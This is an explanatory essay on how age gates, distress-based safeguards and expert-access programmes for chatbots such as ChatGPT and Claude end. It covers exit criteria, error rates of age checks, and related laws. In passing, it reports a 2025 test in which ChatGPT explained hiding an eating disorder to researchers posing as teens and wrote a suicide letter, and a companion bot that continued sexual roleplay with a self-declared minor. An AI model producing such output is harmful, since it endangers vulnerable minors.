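# Protective AI restrictions that set out how they end

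## What is a protective AI restriction, and what would it mean for it to end by design?

A protective AI restriction is a limit that a company or a legislature sets on what a person may do with an AI system, at least partly for that person's own good. Most current examples concern chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answer in ordinary language and decline some requests. Some limits apply to every user, while others apply only to people who are under 18, have not yet verified their identity, or seem to be in trouble. This second kind raises the question of when the limit ends.

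Suppose three people use ChatGPT, and one is 17. OpenAI puts users in a version called ChatGPT for Teens if they give an age from 13 to 17, or if its software estimates from their account use that they are under 18 (usually called age prediction). According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), that version has stronger safeguards around self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit content.

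Another is a security analyst who looks for holes in her employer's software before somebody else finds them. Some of her requests look exactly like an attacker's, so ChatGPT refuses them. OpenAI's Daybreak programme reduces these refusals for people the company has checked and approved, but OpenAI warns applicants that approval is not automatic.

Another example is an adult who told ChatGPT some days ago things that suggested he might hurt himself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that a model writes about such conversations. Because of a note, ChatGPT may give a more guarded answer to a later request that looks harmless by itself. OpenAI keeps the notes for "a limited time", and the announcement gives no figure. Unlike the 17-year-old, who can count the months, this man may not know that anything has changed.

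### Paternalism, soft and hard

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with another party's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes this will improve their welfare or promote their interests, values or good.

Each condition is hard to apply when the first party is a company with a chatbot. On liberty, the same entry discusses a father who doesn't trust one child with money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling with instructions to spend it in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say that the father has taken any liberty away. A ChatGPT user arguably has no more claim to an answer than the child has to the money, and can use other chatbots. The case for calling a restriction interference is stronger when a law imposes it on every provider.

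Whether users consent is also unclear. They accept terms of service when they sign up, but that is weak consent, and the 17-year-old's is weaker still because most US states let minors disown their contracts, as Apthorpe, Frischmann and Shvartzshnaider note in *Online Age Gating* (2026). A company presumably also wants to avoid lawsuits and bad headlines, so if paternalism strictly required acting "only" for the user's good, almost no AI restriction would count as paternalistic. It seems more useful to call a restriction paternalistic to the extent that the user's own good is the reason for it.

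Soft paternalism overrides only choices that are not competent, informed or voluntary. In the standard example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and the bystander who sees him shares no language with him. A soft paternalist would let the bystander hold the man back by force to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the bystander has to let him go. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, gives the general rule that interference is justifiable only when the person's choice of the action was not substantially voluntary.

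Hard paternalism also overrides competent, informed and voluntary choices. A motorcycle-helmet law is an everyday example, at least insofar as its purpose is to protect riders. It applies to riders who have read the accident figures and would still rather ride without a helmet, as well as to those who have never thought about head injuries.

Soft paternalism has a built-in stopping point, because the reason for holding the man at the bridge ends once he understands the danger. Whether a restriction is soft or hard therefore depends partly on how long it lasts. A more guarded chatbot is soft paternalism while a crisis clouds the adult's judgement. If it stays guarded for months after the crisis, it has become hard paternalism, even though the policy is unchanged. The case of the 17-year-old is similar. The rationale for the teen version is soft, since people under 18 are on average less practised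 at judging risk, but a particular 17-year-old may judge it perfectly well.

### Whom the restriction protects

The analyst's case is different because the restriction protects other people rather than her. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The request could be a step towards patching the code or towards breaking into a system that runs it, and its wording doesn't show which. The people at risk are those who own or rely on that system.

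The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two cases. A state that stops a factory from polluting the air is not being paternalistic, because it protects people who never agreed to breathe the smoke. A state that stops a firm from making cigarettes is being paternalistic, because it protects smokers, who did agree to the risk. The entry calls this paternalism impure because the state interferes with more people than those it protects. The analyst's position is closer to the first case, but resembles that of a factory that doesn't pollute and has to prove it.

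Most checks on expertise are like this. An exception would be a chatbot that discussed high doses of a dangerous drug only with clinicians, to protect laypeople who might otherwise treat themselves. On a strict reading, Daybreak is not a protective restriction, but it belongs in the comparison because OpenAI has built a procedure for lifting it one person at a time.

This difference affects what should count as a reason to lift a restriction. If only the user is in danger, proof that she understands the danger is nearly enough. If other people are in danger, the same proof may count against her, since a skilled attacker can do more harm than a clumsy one. Lifting the restriction then requires evidence that she is honest and has a legitimate purpose. OpenAI's stated factors for Daybreak fit this: identity and trust, risk, intended use, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity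 more widely.

Many restrictions protect both the user and other people. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced tighter rules on weapons. For users it classes as teens, it plans to give narrower answers about weapons and security systems even in chats that seem harmless, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). It will also remove practical weapons details even where there is no sign of violent intent, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. A teenager with a weapon might hurt herself or a classmate, and it's difficult to say which risk is the main reason for the rules. The notes that OpenAI keeps after signs of distress also serve both purposes, since they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. To leave a restriction like this, someone has to satisfy both reasons for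 it. Even if an adult could show that he was no longer a danger to himself, that wouldn't address a note about a threat he had made against his brother.

Daybreak also has an age limit. OpenAI turns down any individual whose identity check shows an age under 18, so even a 17-year-old who is very good at finding bugs has to wait.

### Gates for content, capability and vulnerability

Apthorpe and colleagues sort age gates by their purpose. A content-based gate keeps minors away from certain material. Their prominent example is a 2023 Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. A capability-based gate restricts activities that require some competence or maturity, such as signing contracts, voting or serving in the military. "Capability" here means the person's, not the model's as is usual in writing on AI. A vulnerability-based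 gate protects people whom others could easily exploit or manipulate, and it can apply regardless of content. New York's 2024 law against addictive social media feeds for minors fits that description. Protections for older adults, whom Apthorpe and colleagues explicitly include, would also fit.

Some restrictions fit more than one category, and some fit none well. Somebody who wants to keep violent video games from minors may argue that minors are vulnerable to them, but Apthorpe and colleagues would still classify that restriction under content. ChatGPT for Teens fits both content and vulnerability, since it limits sexual material and also says the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence. The distressed adult faces a vulnerability gate that has nothing to do with age. The analyst fits none of the three categories well, because OpenAI is mainly checking whether it can trust her,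 and trust is not a category. The scheme was meant for age gates, so that gap is not a fault in it.

Each type of gate might open differently. Competence tends to grow and then stay, so a capability gate could in principle open once and remain open. Vulnerability comes and goes, so a gate that opens when a crisis passes might have to close again at the next one. An individual minor may be able to demonstrate little that would open a content gate, since the rule rests on a view about what is suitable for an age group. In practice, age, which is easy to check, often serves as a proxy for both capability and vulnerability. Apthorpe and colleagues themselves call it "second-best".

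### Seven ways for a restriction to end

A restriction ends by design when whoever imposes it states in advance a condition that will lift it once met. That condition is an exit criterion, and leaving the restriction by meeting it, at once or in stages, is graduation. Restrictions outside AI suggest seven ways a restriction can end, which differ most in what happens if no one acts.

| What ends the restriction | Who must act | If nobody acts |
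|---|---|---|
| A birthday | Nobody, so long as whoever runs the restriction has the right date | It ends |
| A fixed term | Nobody, unless the rules also call for a request | It ends, or runs on where the rules call for a request |
| A test | The person takes it; someone else has to offer and mark it | It continues |
| A good record | The person stays out of trouble; someone keeps the record and checks it | It continues, unless a clean period counts automatically |
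| A periodic review | The authority behind the restriction reopens the case | It continues, unless the rules make it lapse without renewal |
| A successful petition | The person applies and a decision-maker agrees | It continues |
| The person's own choice | The person alone | It continues |

Only restrictions that end on a set birthday or after a simple fixed term reliably end without anyone having to act. Any other way of ending a restriction favours people who know about that option and have the energy to use it, which is a worry when the restriction is there because the person is struggling.

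A restriction meant to end automatically at a certain birthday can fail to do so. OpenAI's system may flag an account as a teenager's even if its owner gave a date of birth at sign-up, according to *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), a report on the company's support pages by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. An adult flagged this way has to apply for an age check with a live selfie or an identity document, and the restriction ends only if somebody approves the request.

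A restriction with a fixed term can continue after the term ends, as it does with gambling self-exclusion in Britain. People there can ask gambling operators to turn them away for a period they choose. The Gambling Commission's *Self-exclusion*, the regulator's good-practice code for online operators, sets the shortest period on offer at six to twelve months and tells operators to offer periods of up to at least five years. When the chosen period ends, the exclusion stays in force for at least seven more years unless the customer takes positive action to gamble again, which means phoning or turning up in person and then waiting a day. Nobody assesses whether the customer is ready. The Commission explains that the contact is meant to check that the customer has thought about the decision and to put the one-day wait in place.

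The restriction therefore continues after its term expires. Gamstop, a national scheme that blocks people from online gambling, works the same way. According to Gamstop's *My exclusion has expired How do I remove it*, the person must phone to have the block removed, and Gamstop will not remove it early. Gamstop also offers a five-year exclusion that renews itself. Users can switch off the renewal only in the last six months of the term, according to Gamstop's *Can I self exclude for more than five years*, so a person who forgets gets another five years. For betting shops and other premises, the Gambling Commission has the exclusion run on for only six months if the customer does nothing, compared with at least seven years online.

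Self-exclusion begins with consent, so it is not initially paternalism under the three conditions. It comes closer to paternalism if the person changes their mind in the second month and Gamstop holds them to their earlier decision. ChatGPT has a much lighter measure that users can choose to end. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets an adult name someone who may get a notification if the user seems to need support. IT Brief UK reports that the user can remove that contact at any time. But OpenAI, with advice from mental health professionals, decides how long the notes behind ChatGPT's more guarded answers count.

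A petition is the weakest of the seven as a form of design because, strictly speaking, it has no exit criterion. The analyst must buy the right plan, register a hardware security key and pass the identity check before she can get approval, but no set of these conditions guarantees that OpenAI will grant it.

### One person's exit and everyone's

All seven exits release one person from a rule that still applies to others. A company can also drop or loosen the rule itself. The two are easy to confuse because the chatbot starts answering the affected user in both cases.

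In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a loosening of this kind. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), he wrote that ChatGPT had been "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that the company could now relax the restrictions in most cases because it had new tools. The change came from OpenAI's confidence in its own system and did not depend on a user turning 18, passing a test or waiting out a term. Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* (2025) reports that Altman soon added that OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from everyone else. The general loosening therefore left an individual restriction in place for people like the distressed adult.

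A rule that was a mistake from the start should be repealed, since it makes little sense to have people qualify for release from it one at a time. But users cannot bring about a repeal themselves, and they can't rely on a company's promise of one. Altman's announcement had included erotica for verified adults, due around December 2025. OpenAI delayed it twice and then shelved it indefinitely after staff, advisors and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). An adult who had verified her age in readiness would still have been restricted, despite meeting the only condition Altman had named.

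## How does a teenager leave the restricted version of a chatbot?

A teenager can leave ChatGPT for Teens only if she turns 18 or OpenAI's software misclassifies her as an adult. OpenAI launched this version on August 18, 2026, with one set of built-in protections for everyone from 13 to 17, so a user who starts at 13 can expect five years under the same rules unless OpenAI changes them.

### How an account gets in

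Besides users' stated ages, OpenAI relies on age prediction, which it began rolling out in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user talks about. When the model has too little information or its prediction is uncertain, OpenAI applies the safer version. This keeps more minors out of the adult version but also restricts more adults. Most of those adults presumably have new accounts, which have little history.

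Age predictions can also change. Someone who has used the adult version for a year may get an email saying that their account has moved to the restricted version. They can keep using it with the restrictions in place without proving anything.

The restrictions cover more than sex and violence. ChatGPT for Teens blocks romantic and sexual roleplay, and it should not imply that it has feelings or is conscious. It also handles viral challenges and unhealthy dieting with more care. If a student seems to be dodging an assignment, the chatbot steers them towards Study Mode, which asks guiding questions instead of giving the answer. Blocking sexual roleplay keeps unsuitable material from minors, while the homework reminders exist because a student who copies an answer learns less. OpenAI lifts all the restrictions at once, though measures with such different purposes could end at different ages.

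An adult wrongly placed in the restricted version can verify her age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. She selects "Verify age" in her account settings, and Persona asks for a selfie or an identity document, depending on her country, though in Italy it may ask for both. Persona gives OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate but not the images, which Persona deletes within seven days. OpenAI then lifts the teen protections and stops running age prediction on the account.

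In January OpenAI promised that users wrongly placed in the restricted version would "always" have a fast and simple way to leave it. But according to its help page, only people whom an updated age prediction has moved out of the adult version can verify their age at any time. Others have to check whether their account offers the option. On phones, a fault was showing the verification button even to people who couldn't use it. Users also can't correct their date of birth in the settings.

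### What happens at 18

According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, OpenAI notifies the account holder about a week before they turn 18 and sends a reminder on the day or shortly before. A parent with a linked account is also notified. OpenAI then turns off the teen protections and opens the adult features. The parental link ends, so the parent can no longer control settings or receive any safety notifications. The parent can send a new invitation, which has no effect until the 18-year-old accepts it.

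A user who has just turned 18 can turn on a filter called "Reduce sensitive content", which adds some safeguards but does not restore everything in the teen version. The filter is off by default. Gamstop, the British gambling block, instead stays on after its term ends until the customer phones. OpenAI's default treats the 18-year-old as an adult from the first day, but it gives the least protection to people who never open the settings, and someone who is struggling may well be one of them.

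OpenAI is still rolling out these automatic exits. An 18-year-old whose account doesn't have one yet has to verify her age to leave, so she needs to know how to do that.

Teenagers leave the restricted version of ChatGPT on their eighteenth birthday, however mature they are and however they have used it. OpenAI doesn't test their judgement or their understanding of AI, and the help page mentions no exception for an account that has recently set off a safety notification. A 17-year-old who has used ChatGPT for four years without a worrying conversation and can explain why it makes things up will leave at the same age as one who has never thought about that and whose parents received a safety notification about her last week.

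A record of use does count as a clue to age. OpenAI uses topics and hours of activity to estimate a user's age, and the help page allows an account to leave the restricted version when ChatGPT "determines" that its owner is 18 or older, or when a verified date of birth shows it. A 16-year-old whose habits resemble an adult's could therefore leave two years early, but only by accident, because the software estimates age rather than judgement.

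OpenAI tells teenagers who get an exit notice too soon that they can verify their age and stay in the restricted version. Only the teenager can do this, so OpenAI advises parents who spot the error to talk to their child about it. But a 16-year-old who has just gained access to the adult version has a reason not to report the mistake, while an adult wrongly placed in the restricted version has a reason to complain. The complaints OpenAI receives therefore probably come mostly from adults, which makes them a poor guide to how many minors have been wrongly moved to the adult version.

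A later age prediction can put an adult back in the teen version, at 19 or at 30, if she has never verified her age. To make her exit permanent, she has to hand over a selfie or an identity document, after which OpenAI no longer runs predictions on her account.

### Does anything loosen between 13 and 17?

OpenAI's own protections do not loosen as a teenager gets older, but parental controls let families loosen some restrictions themselves. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* (2026), a linked parent can manage quiet hours (when the teen can't use ChatGPT), voice mode, image generation, saved memories, Study Mode, and whether OpenAI may use the conversations to improve its models. OpenAI's picture of the controls also shows a setting for sensitive content. A parent could allow voice mode at 14 and image generation at 15, then remove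 the quiet hours at 17.

Parents could lift the restrictions in stages, but OpenAI suggests no ages or conditions for this in its launch announcement, and a parent can leave everything locked until the teenager's last day on the restricted version. Parents can't read the conversations, so they would have to judge readiness from what they see and hear at home. Both the parent and the teenager also have to opt in, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026), so a teenager whose parents have never heard of the feature doesn't get a staged exit.

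*Access limitations must be part of age-appropriate design*, a position paper from the children's digital-rights charity 5Rights, proposes barring under-13s by default from personalised services, including many chatbots, and then opening riskier features to teenagers in tiers as their capacities develop. The tiers would still open by age, so a 15-year-old with unusually good judgement would have to wait for the next one, though not as long as under a single cutoff at 18.

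### How often age checks go wrong

OpenAI concedes that age prediction "is not perfect". Neither its January announcement nor its help page gives an error rate, so outsiders can't tell from them how many adults end up in the teen version or how many minors stay in the adult one.

Researchers have found large errors near age 18 in other ways of estimating age. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) cites 2024 tests by NIST, the US standards agency, in which even the best face-based algorithms misjudged teenagers' ages by about three to five years on average. An error of that size could put a 17-year-old's age at 20 or 14. This matters for appeals as well as for the original check, because an 18-year-old who disputes OpenAI's prediction with only a selfie may be replacing an estimate based on her habits with one based on her face.

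Estimating age from voices is no easier. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) tested whether general-purpose AI models could identify child speakers as children. In its largest experiment, with 756 attempts per model, Google's Gemini wrongly classified the speaker as over 18 in 5.9% of usable answers, and Nemotron, a model from the chip company Nvidia, did so in 9.3%. In a smaller experiment of 84 attempts, Nemotron's rate was 22.5%. Gemini's answers were also inconsistent. In another set of 84 attempts, it classified 9.5% of speakers as over 18 but only 3.6% as over 13.

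OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no usable answer in any of the 756 attempts. A service that treats a missing answer as "child" would therefore block every child, while one that treats it as "adult" would let every child through. A single accuracy figure is of little use without knowing how the service treats missing answers. OpenAI's policy for its own age prediction is to treat the user as a child when the prediction is unsure, but the policy doesn't show how often that happens.

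Repeated attempts make it more likely that an age check will wrongly pass a child. Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to keep under-16s from having accounts. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance report by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, found that some platforms let children retry the same age check until they passed. If a check wrongly passes a 15-year-old one time in ten and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of seven attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Real attempts are not independent, because the face stays the same, but the child can change the lighting or put on make-up. The regulator also observed that some platforms' messages encouraged users who had already declared an age under 16 to take an age check.

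A government document avoids most of these errors for people who have one. Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* cites a University of Maryland estimate that 2.6 million Americans have no government identification and 34.5 million lack an up-to-date one, with younger people and people of colour over-represented in these groups. This is a problem for an exit at 18, because many people that age have not yet needed a document. Persona accepts several kinds, including residency permits and employment authorisation cards, but OpenAI's help page gives no alternative for an adult who looks 16 and has none of them, such as having a teacher or doctor vouch for her.

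People who do have documents may not want to share them. Joe Mullin, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Transformer that every form of age verification invades privacy. Stores of identity documents attract hackers, and companies or governments may find other uses for them. Persona reduces the danger by deleting its images after seven days, but they are at risk until then, and OpenAI keeps the date of birth. Some cryptographic methods can prove that a person is over 18 without revealing anything else. Alexis Hancock, the foundation's director of engineering, would prefer these, but she points out that someone who proves to the same verifier that she was under 18 last week and is over 18 this week has revealed roughly when she was born. The date of graduation therefore becomes personal data, unless rules limit what the verifier may do with it.

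### What other companies do

Character.AI, where users chat with millions of characters made by other users, has gone further than OpenAI. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, reports that the company had already limited the chat styles open to users aged 16 to 18, and that from November 25, 2025 it barred under-age users from open-ended conversations with characters. A 17-year-old using the service under the old limits therefore lost those conversations instead of earning more freedom. The study also describes enforcement as weak, because a user could sign up with a false age.

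Character.AI told the Australian regulator that it had made, or intended to make, improvements including age checks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Character Technologies*. The regulator's March 2026 review covered Character.AI and three similar services. CADE's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online* reports that most of them relied on the age users declared. Where that is the only check, a child can leave the restricted version by lying about their age.

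ABC News notes that ChatGPT for Teens resembles Instagram's teen accounts, where Meta places people it identifies as minors under stricter limits on content, chat and privacy. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including protections that involve AI chatbots. Google and Apple can also pass an age signal to other companies' apps without disclosing the user's exact birth date. Google bases the signal on data it already holds, and Apple uses the birth date entered when someone sets up the device. The signal could spare an 18-year-old from proving her age to each chatbot, but it would also spread a mistake, or a parent's lie at set-up, to every app that relies on it.

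### What the laws require

The strictest American proposal is the GUARD Act, a Senate bill on AI companions that has not become law. Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* reports that the Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously, clearing it for consideration by the full Senate. The committee voted on April 30, 2026 and reported the amended text on May 11.

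The version of the bill before US Congress sets a single age threshold of 18. On the day the law takes effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze every existing AI companion account until the user proves she is an adult, and typing in a birth date would not be enough. If the check shows that she is a minor, the company would have to deny her access. The bill has no stages for older teenagers and no exception for parental consent. Companies would also have to re-verify adults periodically, probably to catch accounts that have changed hands, so even verified adults would continue to face age checks.

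Another package in Congress leaves more to parents. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously advanced bills requiring AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's access to chatbots. A parent could presumably use such an account to loosen limits gradually. The House passed its own version in June, which does not require companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors. The two chambers still had to settle their differences.

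California has so far preferred warnings to a ban. Its law SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, requires companion chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine, according to TechInformed's *California passes SB 243 first child safety rules for AI chatbots*. Companies must also have a protocol for conversations about self-harm, and users who can show injury from a violation can sue. Minors keep access to the chatbots, and the main change when they turn 18 is that the reminders end.

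Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. According to the summary in California Legislature's *AB 1064*, it would have prohibited making a companion chatbot available to children if the chatbot could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit interactions with them. A company could have won access for all its young users by building a chatbot that wasn't foreseeably capable of those things, but teenagers would have had no way to qualify individually. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom sides with tech lobby in AI companion standoff* reports that TechNet, an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that the bill threatened students' access to useful learning tools. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that backed the bill, planned to try again in 2026.

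Australia lifts some online restrictions at 16 and others at 18, which is a crude form of staging. The minimum age for a social media account is 16. Since March 9, 2026, Australia has also had codes on age-restricted material, which require age checks for generative AI and companion chatbots as well as pornography sites, according to MLex's *Australia introduces age checks for AI-companion chatbots, porn sites* (2026). eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) describes the material covered as that which the national classification scheme reserves for adults. Teenagers therefore gain access to it at 18, including the kind a chatbot can generate.

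None of these laws and bills lets a minor qualify for more access by showing that she is ready for it.

### When access changes overnight

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) used Reddit posts to study what teenagers do when a company takes away something they rely on, as Character.AI did with its ban. They collected 895,600 public posts from 260 communities and used keywords to narrow these to 9,884 that might concern attachment to, or overuse of, chatbots. An AI model then estimated from each text whether a person aged 13 to 17 had probably written it. After cleaning the data, the researchers had the model extract quotations and kept only those that matched the original text exactly, which left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Software grouped the quotations by topic, and two of the researchers read the groups and sorted them into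 seven themes.

One theme, with 401 posts, covers why adolescents are vulnerable to attachment and how they react to restrictions. Some users agreed that there should be limits, and one recommended sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material. They objected to losing everything at once. One wrote that the app had helped their mental health but that they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Others wanted time to adjust and something to use instead. Age checks also put some people off. One user, who feared hacking or exposure, quit after the platform put them in a restricted mode and asked for a face scan.

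While some users complained that the restrictions went too far, one reported that a chatbot continued using sexual language in a roleplay after they said they were under age. Namvarpour and colleagues also describe a user who had a panic attack on finding the site down. That reaction could be a reason to withdraw access slowly, but it is also a reason to worry about giving access at all.

The study can't show how common any of this is. Nobody verified the writers' ages. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labelled as teen-relevant were, but it missed about a quarter of the teen-relevant posts. The researchers also told the model to look especially for dependence and distress, so users who weren't much affected are probably under-represented. All the accounts of restrictions concern losing access, so they offer no evidence on what happens to a user who gains unrestricted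 access overnight at 18. They do support a modest point about notice. OpenAI gives teenagers about a week's warning before it lifts restrictions, but an adult whom an updated prediction moves into the teen version gets an email and a prompt only when it happens.

### The argument over the age line

Some of the people who want a firm line at 18 are parents whose children have died. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She asked a Senate subcommittee for proper age verification to keep everyone under 18 off such chatbots. More than 400 parents wrote in support of the GUARD Act before the committee vote, according to Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns for the bill. ChatGPT's ordinary safeguards also failed in a 2025 test recounted by ABC News, in which researchers posing as vulnerable 13-year-olds got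 it to explain how to hide an eating disorder and to write a suicide letter to their parents. That test predates ChatGPT for Teens, but it explains why promises of a safer product don't satisfy these parents.

Senator Marsha Blackburn compares chatbots to liquor stores and strip clubs, which turn children away without asking how mature they are. Transformer replies that a bouncer who looks at a driving licence doesn't keep a copy of it. The reply seems right about privacy, but it doesn't address the rest of the analogy. Societies use plain age limits for many things because these limits are easy to apply and treat everyone alike.

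An age limit of 18 is also hard for a company to bend. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who supports the GUARD Act, says in his office's *Blumenthal authored bipartisan bill protecting children from AI chatbots* that he is done with companies asking for trust. His distrust would apply even more to a maturity test that a chatbot company wrote and marked itself, because the company gains from having more users with full access and could make the test easy.

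Critics think the harms of the age line outweigh its benefits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed the narrowing of the GUARD Act to AI companions but still opposes it. It objects that adults would have to tie their chatbot use to their real identity, and that penalties of up to $250,000 per violation would push small developers to block all young users. It also gives the example of a parent on military deployment who wants to set up an AI storyteller for a young child but would have no say under the bill. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for a technology-policy think tank, likewise argues against age verification and blanket bans as ineffective borrowings from social media policy. It favours transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

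Her proposal would let a parent who knows the child decide when to loosen a limit, instead of having it loosen at a set age. It works less well for children whose parents are absent, uninterested, or the reason the child is confiding in a chatbot. A default restriction that parents can relax in stages would address some of both sides' concerns, and ChatGPT for Teens already partly works this way. The GUARD Act would prohibit this approach for AI companions.

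Another objection is that a cutoff at 18 ends protection too suddenly. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) point out that regulatory oversight stops at 18 even though the brain regions involved in self-control are still maturing. They divide vulnerability into five factors, including how well a person understands what an AI system is and how easily she can stop using it. These factors vary continuously over a lifetime, and in their scheme more of them raise vulnerability after 65 than at any earlier stage. They therefore want protections that now cover only children to depend on these factors at every age.

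The general point is hard to dispute, since turning 18 doesn't suddenly make anyone better at putting down a phone. But Williams and Scurrell offer less on 18-year-olds specifically. Their chart marks weak self-regulation as a leading concern for ages 13 to 17 but not for ages 18 to 25, so it changes abruptly at the same birthday they criticise as a cutoff. For young adults, they worry more about over-reliance on AI while learning a profession, and they acknowledge that researchers haven't systematically documented that harm.

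It is also unclear how much protection an 18-year-old loses by leaving the teen version. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that for most risks researchers had only proposed a safeguard. Few safeguards had been built and fewer still evaluated, often for technical performance rather than for whether they reduced harm to young people. If the teen version prevents a good deal of harm, removing all its protections in a day is a real risk to some new adults. If it prevents little, the abrupt end matters less, but there is also less reason to keep a capable 17-year-old in it.

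## How does a professional get an expertise restriction lifted?

A security analyst who wants ChatGPT to refuse fewer of her requests has to apply to OpenAI. The company checks who she is and how well she protects her account, then decides at its own discretion. Her restriction has no set end date, unlike a teenager's, which ends at 18.

### What OpenAI offers

OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is part of Daybreak, its set of cybersecurity products. In June 2026 OpenAI described three levels of access: its GPT-5.5 model with standard safeguards, the same model with fewer refusals for approved defenders, and a more permissive version called GPT-5.5-Cyber. On August 10 it added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

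Without approval, the analyst can still have ChatGPT review her code for flaws and help patch them. Blue reduces refusals for other defensive work, such as analysing malicious software or responding to a break-in. Red is for authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, which security teams carry out to find weaknesses before criminals do. Only organisations can apply for Red, and they need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model.

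Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. The analyst could therefore pass every check open to an individual and still meet the usual refusals on OpenAI's latest models. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI expected access to broaden as verification and misuse monitoring improved. Access to any given model may well broaden this way, but the wait can start again with each new model.

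### Getting access and losing it

An individual applicant needs a paid plan, a security key (a small device that proves she is the one signing in) and a stricter sign-in setting called Advanced Account Security. A passkey saved on her phone doesn't count as a security key. She can start the identity check only once all of this is in place. OpenAI may also ask about her organisation, its security capabilities and the work she has in mind. It lists the factors it weighs but doesn't say how much each one counts or what would be enough. Signing a contract doesn't guarantee access.

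Once she is approved, she still has to turn on the reduced refusals, and the model can still decline a request that looks risky or ambiguous. OpenAI said in May that its safeguards would still block malicious activity such as stealing credentials or exploiting other people's systems. She may use Daybreak only on systems she owns or has explicit permission to test, and she can't share her access with customers.

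A professional can lose approval by turning off the security setting or removing her last qualifying key. To regain it after fixing the problem, she has to verify her identity again and go through another review, which OpenAI warns may not succeed.

Users can also lose access without doing anything wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts it affected. It apologised, called the fault its own error, and told those users to reapply under the current requirements, again without promising to restore access. Some of them may have been given access wrongly because of the fault, but users who had done everything right also had to reapply. If OpenAI rejects a new application, its support staff can't overrule the decision or give details of the checks behind it.

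### Anthropic's more detailed list

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a comparable scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, and building tools for them | Organisations | Two weeks, though reviews are running late |
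| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

For Red Team Access, Anthropic lists the evidence each kind of applicant should send. A company's own team has to show that the company runs a serious security programme, for instance with a recognised certificate or a scheme that has run for at least 12 months and pays outsiders who report flaws. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. To show competence, it can offer its members' professional certificates, public work such as conference talks, or a redacted internal test report.

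A firm that tests other companies' systems can also offer one of several kinds of proof, such as a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm with no such proof can be considered if it has been registered for at least a year, has public information about its services, employs two certified testers, and can document a recent job.

This is much more than OpenAI publishes, and it gives applicants something to work towards, though Anthropic warns that matching a row "doesn't guarantee approval." A refused applicant can try again after seven days with better evidence. An applicant who asks for a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of the request.

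### Biology is mostly for institutions

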